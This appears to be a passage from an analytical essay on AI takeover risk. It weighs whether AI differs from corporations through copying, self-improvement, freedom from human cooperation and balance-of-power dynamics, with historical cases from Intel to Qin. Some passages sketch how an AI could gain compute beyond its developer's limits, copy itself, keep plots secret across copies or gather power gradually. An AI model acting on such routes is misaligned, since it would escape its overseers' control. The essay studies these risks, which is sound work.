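When a company wants more good engineers, it has to find them, persuade them to leave their jobs and wait while they learn how it works. The developer of an AI model can load the same file onto more chips, and each copy has every skill the model had when the developer saved it. AI systems may also help design better versions of themselves, while a company cannot design better versions of its staff. Like the difference in speed, copying and self-improvement count against premise 5 of the corporation argument, that AI resembles organisations.

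### Why a company cannot copy itself

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave the classic explanation in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They thought a company keeps most of what it knows in its routines, the regular ways in which it takes orders, checks loans or repairs machines. No manual contains a whole routine. Each employee knows one part and how to respond to colleagues, and they remember it mainly by doing it. A routine also rests on a settlement over who does what and who gives the orders, which Nelson and Winter compared to a truce. A new branch lacks both the practice and the settlement, even if head office sends it every document.

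Many companies still grow by opening much the same business again and again. Winter and Szulanski (2001), in *Replication as Strategy*, found this in more than 60 industries and noted that people sometimes call it the McDonald's approach. The management scholar Nicolai Foss explains in *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (2009) that the company first works out a template. The template approximates what Winter and Szulanski call the "Arrow core", a full and correct account of which features of the business are worth copying and where they would work. The company can only approximate it because nobody knows exactly why a successful shop succeeds. The reason might be the layout, the prices or an unusually good manager.

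*Reproducing Knowledge*, by Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, examined an American franchise that sells photocopying, office supplies and business services to small offices. The study covered nearly 2,500 outlets, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, and found that those which departed from the template were more likely to fail, although managers often believe that a new outlet should adapt to its neighbourhood. Even in a business this simple, owners could ruin an outlet by changing things that looked unimportant.

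### Intel's exact copies

Intel probably tried harder than any other company to copy its own skill. In the 1980s its factories each learned the same lessons separately, and its output of working chips fell every time it moved a new manufacturing process from the development plant to a factory. According to Intel (1998), the drop was so predictable that it was called the "Intel U", after the shape of the curve. For one generation of chips, a reliability problem delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and matching the original plant's results took about a year.

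In the 1990s Intel adopted a rule called "Copy Exactly". Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, including the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them, unless copying was physically impossible or a change offered an overwhelming advantage. Intel would not let an engineer use a different pump with fewer bends, even with a promise to keep the pressure the same. The length of a cooling hose had once had a catastrophic effect, and nobody could list in advance all the other details that mattered. The rule let Intel copy knowledge it could not write down.

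The rule worked well. Two new factories matched the development plant's results from the start. When a subtle fault appeared, engineers traced it within a week to a typing error in the settings, because almost everything else was identical. But the rule needed constant audits, and any improvement had to be made at all the sites at the same time. It also went against the engineers' habits, since their schools had treated copying as cheating and their careers had rewarded them for improving things.

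Even then, Intel was copying a production process, not the whole company. The new factory did not come with a second research department or board of directors. It still needed its own workers and was extremely expensive. Intel has more recently estimated that a fully equipped factory costs about $10 billion and takes 6,000 construction workers about three years to build.

### Doubling a staff and doubling a model

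Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its main internal platform. (An agent here is a copy of a model that carries out a task over many steps.) Suppose a company with 30,000 agents and 30,000 engineers wanted to double both.

The growth of the leading AI companies is a generous guide to how fast a company can add engineers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that these companies' total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, which means doubling in roughly eight to twelve months. I will assume an engineer costs $300,000 a year and works 2,000 hours.

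According to gentic.news, Claude agents working on an AI-safety problem in a recent experiment closed 97% of a performance gap, using 800 hours of computing that cost about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. If each hour of computing was one agent working for an hour, an agent cost about $22.50 an hour.

| | 30,000 more engineers | 30,000 more agents |
|---|---|---|
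| Time needed | 8 to 12 months | Minutes or hours, if the chips are free |
| Cost a year | $9 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Hours worked a year | 60 million | 263 million |
| Cost per hour | $150 | $22.50 |
| Skill on the first day | Varies, and they must learn the company's ways | The same as the existing agents |

The yearly costs of agents and people are closer than one might expect, because the agents work around the clock. But an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's. The safety problem came with a score that showed the agents how well they were doing, and their hours are worth much less on work that needs a person's judgement.

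How much faster a company can add AI agents than hire people depends on whether it has spare chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months, which is barely faster than the leading companies hire. A company already using all its chips to run agents would gain little speed from being able to copy them. But most companies use chips for several purposes and can shift them between uses. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. That share doubled about every four weeks, far faster than any large employer could hire skilled people.

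Hiring also mostly moves skill from one employer to another, while copying a model adds to the world's total. If one company recruits a thousand excellent chip designers, other employers have a thousand fewer.

### Changing how an organisation thinks

Companies do improve themselves, but slowly. The historian Christophe Lécuyer writes that by 1985 Intel's weakness in manufacturing clearly threatened its survival. Its managers adopted Japanese methods, made production more scientific and standardised the factories, and Intel caught up with the Japanese by the early 1990s. These reforms changed what the engineers did without improving their memories or letting them hold more of a problem in mind at once.

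Arbital objects to the corporation argument that people do nearly all of a company's thinking, so the company cannot change most of the basic processes on which it runs. Attempts to do so tend to produce bureaucracy and internal regulations. This slightly underestimates organisations, since writing, accounting and computers have greatly changed what a group of people can work out together. Benthall's example of organisations that pay for AI research is different, because they get smarter by adding something other than people.

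AI developers can change the model itself by training a successor on different data or with a different design, and AI systems now do a growing share of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which a system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. Anthropic has also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research session. Its best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

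In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic rated the work with its own models, so the figures deserve some caution.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, AI has made the company's research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. Yet its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Amdahl's law can reconcile the two figures. If writing code became eight times as fast and the whole job less than twice as fast, writing code originally took at most about 57% of the working time. The Decoder reports that people at Anthropic have to review the code, and that their reviews have become the new bottleneck.

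### Whether the loop can feed itself

A better AI system can help researchers find better training methods, which lead to a better system. Cunningham and colleagues asked when this loop would speed up without more people or chips. They measured methods by their efficiency, meaning how little computing power developers need to train a model of a given ability.

Better methods get harder to find. Efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, which suggests that each doubling of efficiency needs about twice as much research effort as the last to arrive as quickly. A doubling of efficiency also raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, by about 4.5 points. For the self-improvement loop to sustain itself, that gain alone must roughly double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

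Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% a point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. If AI had only doubled their productivity, the most that Anthropic's risk report allows, the gain per point would be about 4%.

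But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. With a twofold gain, it would be about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also believe the return has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The evidence suggests that the loop exists and is getting stronger, but nobody has shown that it can run by itself.

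Crossing the threshold might also produce only a brief acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the computing for that process to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. The acceleration would then stop until somebody improved the other process.

A narrower acceleration is also possible. AI may improve a lot at work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, but much less at work that is hard to check. A takeover plan would be hard to check because nobody can rehearse it.

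### Shared errors

Copies of an AI make the same kinds of mistakes. In the earlier model of a company choosing the best of its employees' ideas, the best idea from ten people would be worth about 122 on average if their ideas had a correlation of 0.5. The best idea from a thousand copies of an equally able AI would be worth about 120 if their ideas had a correlation of 0.9, though that correlation is only a guess.

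Identical copies of a model are poor critics of one another, and a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest. The Slammer worm spread so fast because so many computers were running the same faulty program. Intel had a similar worry about its Copy Exactly rule and warned engineers not to use it while developing a new process, because it would stifle invention. AI developers can reduce these problems by varying the copies' instructions or using several different models.

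### Exchanging information

Copies of an AI start with the same skills, but each soon learns things the others don't know. According to Arbital, a future machine could avoid these gaps by running as one large mind instead of many small ones that talk to each other. Today's agents mostly send each other written messages, much as people do, but read them far faster.

Commenters on Benthall's post disagreed about how much coordination limits growth. One wrote that doubling the number of processors never doubles the speed, because the work of coordinating them grows too. Another gave the example of a database split into billions of pieces, with a directory to locate each one. Adding a layer of directories requires one more lookup and makes room for billions of times as many pieces, so the system could outgrow the planet before coordination became a serious problem. This argument applies to searching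 files or guessing passwords, but much less to writing one coherent plan.

### Other people's chips

Copies of an AI need hardware, and they compete for it with the research that might improve them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of its products. A million agents with good ideas would have to wait for machines to test those ideas. Many improvements in training methods have also been useful mainly in larger training runs, so better methods might stop helping if the supply of chips stopped growing.

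The chips come from factories like Intel's that take years to build, and they sit in data centres that need land, electricity and permission. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Whoever owns the machines decides how many copies run on them. An AI that wanted more copies than its developer allowed would have to rent, steal or be given computers elsewhere. But it would need only a copy of its own file and enough chips to run it, with no new factory or trained staff.

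## Dependence on the cooperation of people

A company needs its staff's cooperation as well as their skills, and sometimes they refuse to do what it asks. The idea that an organisation can do only what enough people will carry out is nearly five centuries old. An AI system might act without people's cooperation, which may be the kind of difference Grace asked her critics to name.

### Why rulers need their subjects

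In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1548, the French student Étienne de La Boétie asked why a million people put up with a tyrant who has only two eyes and two hands. He answered that the tyrant's spies and soldiers are eyes and hands that his subjects lend him. La Boétie argued that the subjects could free themselves without fighting, because the tyrant would fall if they stopped serving him.

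La Boétie blamed people's obedience to tyrants partly on habit, since those born under a tyrant know nothing else, and partly on bribes such as free food and games. But he thought tyranny depended mainly on a chain of people who profit from it. Five or six men close to the tyrant share his plunder, six hundred profit under them, and the six hundred promote six thousand more, until almost as many people gain from tyranny as would like to be free. Those close to the tyrant can also turn on him. La Boétie observed that guards killed more Roman emperors than they saved, and insiders have removed most modern dictators.

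The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant people's belief that the government is useful to them or has a right to rule. A sultan might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to persuade his soldiers. Hume did not think fear could be the foundation of a ruler's power, because one man's physical strength can threaten only a few people. People fear a tyrant because they expect others to obey him. Elsewhere Hume noted that the sultan could take any one subject's life but could not impose a new tax.

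The American political scientist Gene Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, turned this idea into advice for protesters. He listed six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who help, their skills, habits of obedience, material resources and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, and a ruler who wants more detailed control needs more of it. Even punishment works only if police are willing to inflict it and its victims fear it.

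Sharp was less optimistic than La Boétie about how easily people can stop obeying. He thought refusal had to be widespread, continue after the punishments start, and be organised through bodies that can act independently, such as churches, trade unions and local governments. A government that has destroyed such bodies can deal with its opponents one at a time.

Brian Martin's review, *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, calls this the consent theory of power. He objects that the division into rulers and subjects is too simple for systems such as capitalism and bureaucracy, where most people have some power over others and are also subject to others' power. "Consent" also poorly describes a prisoner digging a ditch at gunpoint. The theory applies better to the guard, who could usually refuse.

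### Why support can collapse suddenly

Subjects who would all like to refuse may still obey, because each sees the others obeying. The economist Timur Kuran based a theory of revolutions on this in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). He assumed that people choose which side to support in public by weighing the reward for supporting it, which grows with its number of supporters, against the discomfort of hiding what they really think. He also assumed that they ignore their own effect on the outcome, because one person hardly matters.

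Let *x* be how much someone privately dislikes the government, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of people who already oppose it openly. In a simple version of the model, opposing the government is worth *S* + *x* to that person, and supporting it is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). The person therefore joins the opposition once

*S* + *x* ≥ 1

Someone whose dislike is 0.8, for example, waits until 20% of people have come out against the government.

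In a group of ten people, dislike of the government might be 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first person protests alone. Nobody follows, even though half the group would rather see the government go, because only 10% are protesting and the next two people will join only at 20%. If the police insult one of the two at 0.8 and his dislike rises to 0.9, 10% is enough for him to join. That makes 20%, which brings in the other person at 0.8. The resulting 30% brings in the person at 0.7, and so on until all ten oppose the government in public, including the four who privately prefer it.

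Kuran thinks this is why revolutions surprise people who had every reason to expect them. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled sixteen months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. The theory is hard to test because the most important facts stay hidden until afterwards. But it explains how an organisation's control can look complete shortly before it fails, and how a government that most people dislike can last for decades.

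### The record of 323 campaigns

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupying power or win independence for a territory. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the mainly violent ones 26%. According to the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's slides on the study (2016), the data also cover how many people took part at the peak, how the government responded, whether another country helped, and whether soldiers or police changed sides.

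Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation fits the consent theory. They argue that peaceful campaigns attract more people than armed groups, which rely on relatively few active fighters. They also argue that peaceful campaigns give a government less excuse to shoot and are better at getting the regime's supporters to change sides.

There are two reasons to doubt the size of the difference. The study covers only major campaigns, so it leaves out movements that the police crushed while they were small. Campaigners also choose methods to suit their circumstances, and may march where the government already seems weak but take up arms where marching would be suicidal. Chenoweth replies that the advantage of nonviolence remains after allowing for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength.

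That reply is now disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026), Charles Crabtree and John Holbein re-ran the analysis in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. They found that some results had been misreported in the book's favour, and that the advantage of nonviolence did not survive modest changes to the statistical model. They stress that this doesn't show that nonviolence fails. Chenoweth and Stephan now have an erratum and thirteen pages of corrected tables, last updated in April 2026.

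Refusal also works better for some people than for others. *Resistance is not futile* (2026), a study of ethnic minorities, found that campaigns made up only of politically excluded groups succeed less often than those made up only of privileged groups, though excluded groups still did better with peaceful methods than with violent ones. One likely reason excluded groups succeed less often is that a government can more easily do without the cooperation of people it has already shut out.

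Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counted 628 campaigns up to 2019. Of those that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded, where success means reaching the goal within a year of the campaign's peak. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and fewer than 8% of violent ones have succeeded. Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements, which have shrunk and rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s and 1.3% after 2010.

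Activists often cite a threshold of 3.5% of the population. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) states that authoritarian governments have "almost always been forced to yield" when that share takes part in a peak event. Bahrain is an exception, since its government crushed a 2011 movement that had drawn about 6% of the population.

The corporation argument depends on unarmed people being able to defeat an armed government, which has happened often. It doesn't require peaceful protest to work better than war. Chenoweth's figures imply that at least 130 nonviolent campaigns have succeeded since 1900, though about a third of all the nonviolent campaigns in the data achieved nothing.

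### The opening of the Berlin border

East Germans had refused to cooperate before, in June 1953, when hundreds of thousands of them went on strike or demonstrated and Soviet tanks put them down. La Boétie's tyrant depends on his own people, but the East German government could also rely on the Soviet army. By the autumn of 1989 Gorbachev was no longer willing to provide that support. Tens of thousands of East Germans were leaving through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and on 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while the security forces did not intervene.

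On 9 November the government approved new rules that would let people apply for permission to travel to the West. It planned to announce them the next morning, but Egon Krenz, the party leader, gave the text to the party's spokesman, Günter Schabowski, who had missed the discussion. Just before seven that evening Schabowski read it out at a press conference. When a journalist asked when the rules took effect, he looked through his papers and said that, as far as he knew, they took effect immediately.

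Western news agencies wrongly reported that the border was open, and thousands of East Germans, who watched Western television, went to the crossings to see. At Bornholmer Strasse the senior passport officer was Harald Jäger, a lieutenant colonel in the Stasi who had worked on the border for about 25 years. He repeatedly telephoned his superiors for instructions. They eventually told him to let the loudest people out and stamp their papers so that they could not come back. This encouraged the rest of the crowd. At about half past eleven, with thousands pushing towards the barrier and still no useful orders, Jäger told his men to open it. The other crossings followed.

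Jäger, who was not a dissident, later said he was afraid that people would die in the crush and angry with superiors who seemed to doubt his account of what was happening. The crowd had grown because each person expected the others to be there, as in Kuran's theory. The government lost control of its border in one evening because a few dozen men would not or could not keep holding it.

One officer's refusal doesn't always stop an order from being carried out. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused the Chinese government's order to send his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and found other officers, and in June the army killed hundreds of people and possibly many more. The Chinese leadership had weeks to find replacements, while Jäger's superiors had no replacements and no time to find any.

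### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board was that of the non-profit organisation that controlled the business, and the board's duty was to make sure AI benefited humanity. Investors could not overrule it, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on it.

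Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night it appointed a new interim chief executive instead, and within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join them there unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board that included only one of those four.

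OpenAI's board gave in because the company would have had very little left if it lost nearly all its researchers and engineers at once. Nobody went to court or questioned the board's legal power to dismiss Altman. The employees were also in an unusually strong position. They were hard to replace, they acted together, and Microsoft had told them it would have jobs for them, so they risked far less by leaving than most people in history who have refused to cooperate.

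Their motives were mixed. Many were loyal to Altman, and many were angry that the board would not explain itself. They also had money at stake, because his departure put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In their letter, they complained that the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety. Even so, the staff had overridden the board, whose job was to put the public ahead of the company. The same letter would have worked just as well if the board had been trying to stop something dangerous. Members who can refuse orders protect whatever they care about, which may not include the rest of humanity.

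### How often people go along

The best-known experiments on obedience began at Yale in 1961. The psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a memory study. An experimenter asked each of them to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, using thirty switches that rose from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue, using up to four set phrases. In the basic version, 26 of 40 men went up to 450 volts.

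Milgram then changed the details, and the results varied enormously.

| Version of the experiment | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The victim is in the next room | 65% |
| The victim is in the same room | 40% |
| The experimenter gives his orders by telephone | about 20% |
| Two other "volunteers" (actors) refuse first | 10% |
| Somebody else works the switches and the volunteer only assists | 92.5% |

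The last two rows matter most for organisations. People refuse much more readily when they see others refuse, which is how revolutions start in Kuran's account. But they rarely refuse when their own part is small, as it is for most people in an organisation.

Later research complicates Milgram's result. Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archive, found that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people harder, and that many volunteers suspected the shocks were fake. Those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. In 2009 Jerry Burger repeated the experiment up to 150 volts, which he considered ethically safe, and 70% of his volunteers were ready to continue. Nobody went on after hearing the fourth phrase, which tells volunteers they have no choice and is the closest to a direct order. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher conclude that people continue because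 they believe in the purpose of the research, not because they blindly obey. This is only mildly comforting, since most organisations can persuade their staff that the work is worthwhile.

In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning used members' testimony to reconstruct what Reserve Police Battalion 101 did in occupied Poland. Most of its nearly 500 men were middle-aged, and many were working-class men from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942, outside the village of Józefów, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them with tears in his eyes that they had to shoot the village's Jewish women, children and old people. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. More dropped out once the shooting began, and Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads avoided killing. The rest shot about 1,500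 people that day.

Trapp punished none of the men who declined. Browning points out that in decades of trials no defence lawyer produced a case in which a German suffered severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. He attributes the men's behaviour largely to conformity, since a man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same records, blamed a murderous antisemitism that he thought most Germans shared. On either account, the organisation could tolerate some refusals. For later massacres it brought in auxiliaries from further east to do much of the shooting, and gave most of the policemen jobs such as guarding and rounding up victims. By the end the battalion had taken part in the deaths of at least 83,000 people.

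Companies rarely ask for anything like this, and they usually need less than obedience. In December 1953, after experiments had linked cigarettes to cancer, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at a New York hotel and agreed on a joint publicity campaign. For the next four decades the industry denied or questioned what its own scientists were finding. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." Tens of thousands of people worked for these companies, and most of them only grew, packed or advertised a legal product. Serious leaks came only in the 1990s, from a former head of research, Jeffrey Wigand, and a paralegal who had copied thousands of documents. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law, and smoking still kills about 480,000 Americans a year.

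### Conscience, self-interest and the consent of outsiders

People who say that companies are safe because they consist of humans may be thinking of the members' conscience, the members' self-interest or the consent of outsiders, each of which restrains a company in a different way.

Conscience is the weakest, judging by Józefów and the tobacco industry. An organisation can replace people who refuse, divide the work until no part of it feels wrong, or hire others to do the worst of it. Conscience works better against secret plots, because a single person can expose them. If 500 people must keep a plot secret and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. The choices of 500 copies of one AI model would not be independent. If the model were disposed to keep quiet, all the copies might do so, but if a developer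 managed to train it to report such plots, nearly every copy might report them.

Self-interest is a stronger safeguard in one respect, because hardly any employee would help with a plan that killed the staff and everybody else. But a takeover need not harm the people who carry it out. Robert Clive's officers in Bengal got rich, and La Boétie's six thousand expected to. Self-interest therefore protects humanity from being wiped out by a company much better than it protects outsiders from being ruled by one. An AI system that replaced the staff would have no such stake in human survival, because it doesn't need air, food or a living family.

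The strongest barrier to a takeover is the need for outsiders' consent. An organisation can choose its members, but it cannot choose its customers, its voters or the workers in other firms who supply its power and food. These people don't have to be brave or well informed to withhold their cooperation. A company fails if enough people stop buying from it, and a government is in serious trouble if enough people stop going to work. A takeover also has to be irreversible, so the organisation would need the cooperation of people not yet born, who might dislike the arrangement more than their parents did.

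The need for people's cooperation does very little to protect individuals. Mao's government ruled hundreds of millions of people who could not effectively withdraw their consent. But even Mao needed peasants to grow the grain and soldiers to collect it. A ruler who depends on human work can't get rid of humans in general, and he can't stop his officials and successors from changing their minds.

An AI system would be less constrained by the need for human cooperation to the extent that it could get its electricity, chips and defences without human workers. A strike or boycott puts pressure on an organisation only if the organisation needs the strikers' work or the customers' money. Hume's claim that force is always on the side of the governed also depends on soldiers being people, so it would be false of a government whose soldiers were machines.

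No AI system can do without people's cooperation yet, since people still build and run the power stations and chip factories. Grace imagines a future in which AI systems own no property, cannot vote and are distrusted everywhere, so they gain little power. Even then, she sees a danger that people would willingly hand them power because they are very persuasive. The behavior of Milgram's volunteers and of tobacco company employees suggests a more ordinary possibility, that people might keep working for an AI because the pay is good and no single day's work seems very important.

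## Rival companies and states as a check

Customers and staff can refuse to help an organisation, but each of them is much weaker than it is, while other organisations may be just as strong. Microsoft has to compete with Google and obey the American government, and the American government has to consider what China's would do. On this view, no company or state has taken over the world because another organisation of similar strength has always prevented it. Hanson relies on this argument when he expects competition and law to keep AI under control.

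### Why states might balance

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the idea of a balance of power its most influential modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no government above them, so each has to look after its own survival. When one grows strong enough to threaten the rest, they build up their own armies and economies, which Waltz called internal balancing, or form alliances, which he called external balancing. The balance results from each state's wish to survive, even if no state wants it for its own sake.

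Another political scientist, Robert Gilpin, argued that conquest also becomes more expensive as it goes on, until each new province costs more than it brings in. An army loses strength as it moves away from home, and a conqueror has to govern people who oppose his rule.

The weak point in Waltz's account is that fighting harms a state, and a state that stays out still benefits if the others win. Suppose six equal states face a seventh that is three times as strong as any one of them, so that any four can defeat it. A state loses 2 by fighting and 10 by living under the conqueror. If three states are certain to fight, a fourth should join them, because losing 2 is better than losing 10. If four are already fighting, a fifth does better by staying out. If only two will fight, a third that joins them loses 2 and still falls under the conqueror. The states may therefore settle on an alliance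 of exactly four or on no alliance at all. If four do ally, each state would prefer to be one of the two that stay out.

Delay makes their position much worse. If the strong state conquers one neighbour and adds that neighbour's strength to its own, the remaining five states can win only if they all fight. If it conquers two, the remaining four lose even if they all fight.

### Napoleon and Hitler

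European states formed seven coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France between 1792 and 1815, and the first five failed. Napoleon was good at isolating his enemies, and when he invaded Russia in 1812, Austria and Prussia sent troops to help him. Both countries changed sides the next year, after he had lost most of his army, and the sixth coalition drove him from power in 1814. The seventh defeated him at Waterloo after he returned to power.

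Hitler's opponents were slow too. Britain and France let him take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. The Soviet Union signed a pact with him in August 1939, divided Poland with him, and sold him oil and grain until he invaded it in June 1941. The United States entered the war that December, when Germany already controlled most of continental Europe. The coalition that defeated him was far stronger than Germany, but it came together largely because Hitler had attacked one of its three main members and declared war on another.

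In both cases the outcome fits Waltz's theory better than the process does. John Vasquez argues that Napoleon lost because he expanded too far, whether or not anyone balanced against him. Victoria Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), answers that anyone who wants to rule a whole continent must eventually attack neutrals and former allies, so what matters is how well they plan their expansion. Her main example of planning it well is Qin, a state in ancient China that overcame all its rivals.

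### Qin's conquest of China

Waltz cited the ancient Chinese states as evidence that balancing works the same way everywhere. Their history fits his claim for about three centuries, during which Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each tried to dominate the others and failed because of hostile alliances, overexpansion or internal quarrels. But by 221 BCE Qin had conquered every other major state.

Qin began as one of the weaker powers. In 356 BCE its rulers started a series of reforms, mostly copied from their neighbours but applied more thoroughly. They set up a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages that reached individual households. They gave land to every registered man and taxed nearly everything he produced above subsistence. They conscripted the whole male population, rewarded soldiers with land and honours, and punished desertion with torture or death. By Hui's count, Qin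 started 11 of the 161 wars involving at least one great power in the three centuries before the reforms, and 51 of the 95 in the 135 years after them.

The other states saw the danger, at least in principle. From the 330s BCE, some diplomats promoted a strategy called *hezong*, in which the weaker states would unite against Qin. But the six main rivals fought one another for territory in 27 of those 95 wars, and Qin often invaded a state while it was fighting a neighbour. Qin fought 51 wars but faced only eight allied responses. It defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three beat Qin, but not decisively.

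It was also unclear for a long time which state the others should fear. Qi looked more threatening than Qin until about 288 BCE, and Qin encouraged the others to ally against Qi. Qin stood out as the greatest danger only after they crushed Qi in 284 BCE, and by then most of the states that might have stopped it were badly weakened.

Qin's rulers used deception and bribery against rival states. In 341 BCE their commander invited his opponent from Wei to peace talks and captured him. In 312 BCE they offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon its alliance with Qi, then handed over only six. When an allied army under a general from Wei defeated them in 247 BCE, they bribed officials to spread a rumour that he wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance collapsed. Qin also killed defeated soldiers in huge numbers so that its enemies could not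 rebuild their armies.

By 257 BCE Qin held about half the territory of all the states, and the other six together could no longer match it. As in the example of the seven states, balancing stopped working once the conqueror had taken enough territory from the others. An alliance still beat Qin in a battle ten years later, so Qin's success was not quite inevitable. But Qin began its final campaign in 236 BCE and conquered the remaining states one after another, bribing officials to prevent a last alliance.

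Hui thinks that Napoleon came close to following the same path and explains his failure mainly by what he lacked.

| | Qin | Napoleonic France |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Part of about 20 million in all the warring states | About 25 million |
| Largest invasions | 600,000 soldiers, all its own | 600,000 soldiers, half of them from allies |
| Reforms | Copied from neighbours and extended over more than a century | New, and introduced within about two decades |
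| How rivals saw it | One threat among several until 284 BCE | An obvious threat to everyone |
| Defeated armies | Qin killed them | Many recovered and fought again |

Napoleon inherited the debts of the French kings, whose predecessors had paid for wars by hiring mercenaries, borrowing at ruinous rates and selling public offices. He depended on allies, and Britain could use its wealth to lure them away.

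Two cases two thousand years apart aren't enough to show which of these differences mattered. Hui rejects the explanation that China's geography made it easier to conquer, noting that it also had mountain ranges and great rivers, and she doubts that ancient weapons favoured the attacker more than artillery did. But she offers her theory as a way to understand particular histories and warns against pushing its predictions too far.

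Qin's empire lasted only until 206 BCE. The First Emperor kept expanding it, and taxes and forced labour became so heavy that people had little to lose by rebelling. But the Han dynasty soon reunited China using much of Qin's administration. China has broken apart several times since, and each time someone has reunited most of it.

Qin looked like one ambitious state among several, offered each of the others a deal that seemed good at the time, and used each gain to grow stronger. It therefore did not have to outgrow all its rivals combined before they could see it as a threat. An AI system could gather power in much the same way, and its early gains might look like ordinary commercial success.

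### How often balancing has failed

China might have been an exception, since nearly all the evidence for Waltz's theory comes from Europe after 1500 and the global politics that followed. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight studies of other times and places: Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome (two studies), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

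Strong states repeatedly dominated these systems. The editors conclude that much of what scholars believe about the balance of power "does not survive contact with non-European evidence". *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), a joint article by the same researchers, reports that the eight cases span more than two thousand years and contradict any theory in which states tend towards a balance.

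The editors suggest several reasons why balancing fails. States hope others will do the fighting, or they join the stronger side for a share of the spoils. They are often unsure which neighbour is the real danger. They could strengthen themselves by copying a rival's reforms, but powerful people at home may lose by those reforms and resist them. Alliances of small cities and tribes tend to break up when they face a single large empire for a long time.

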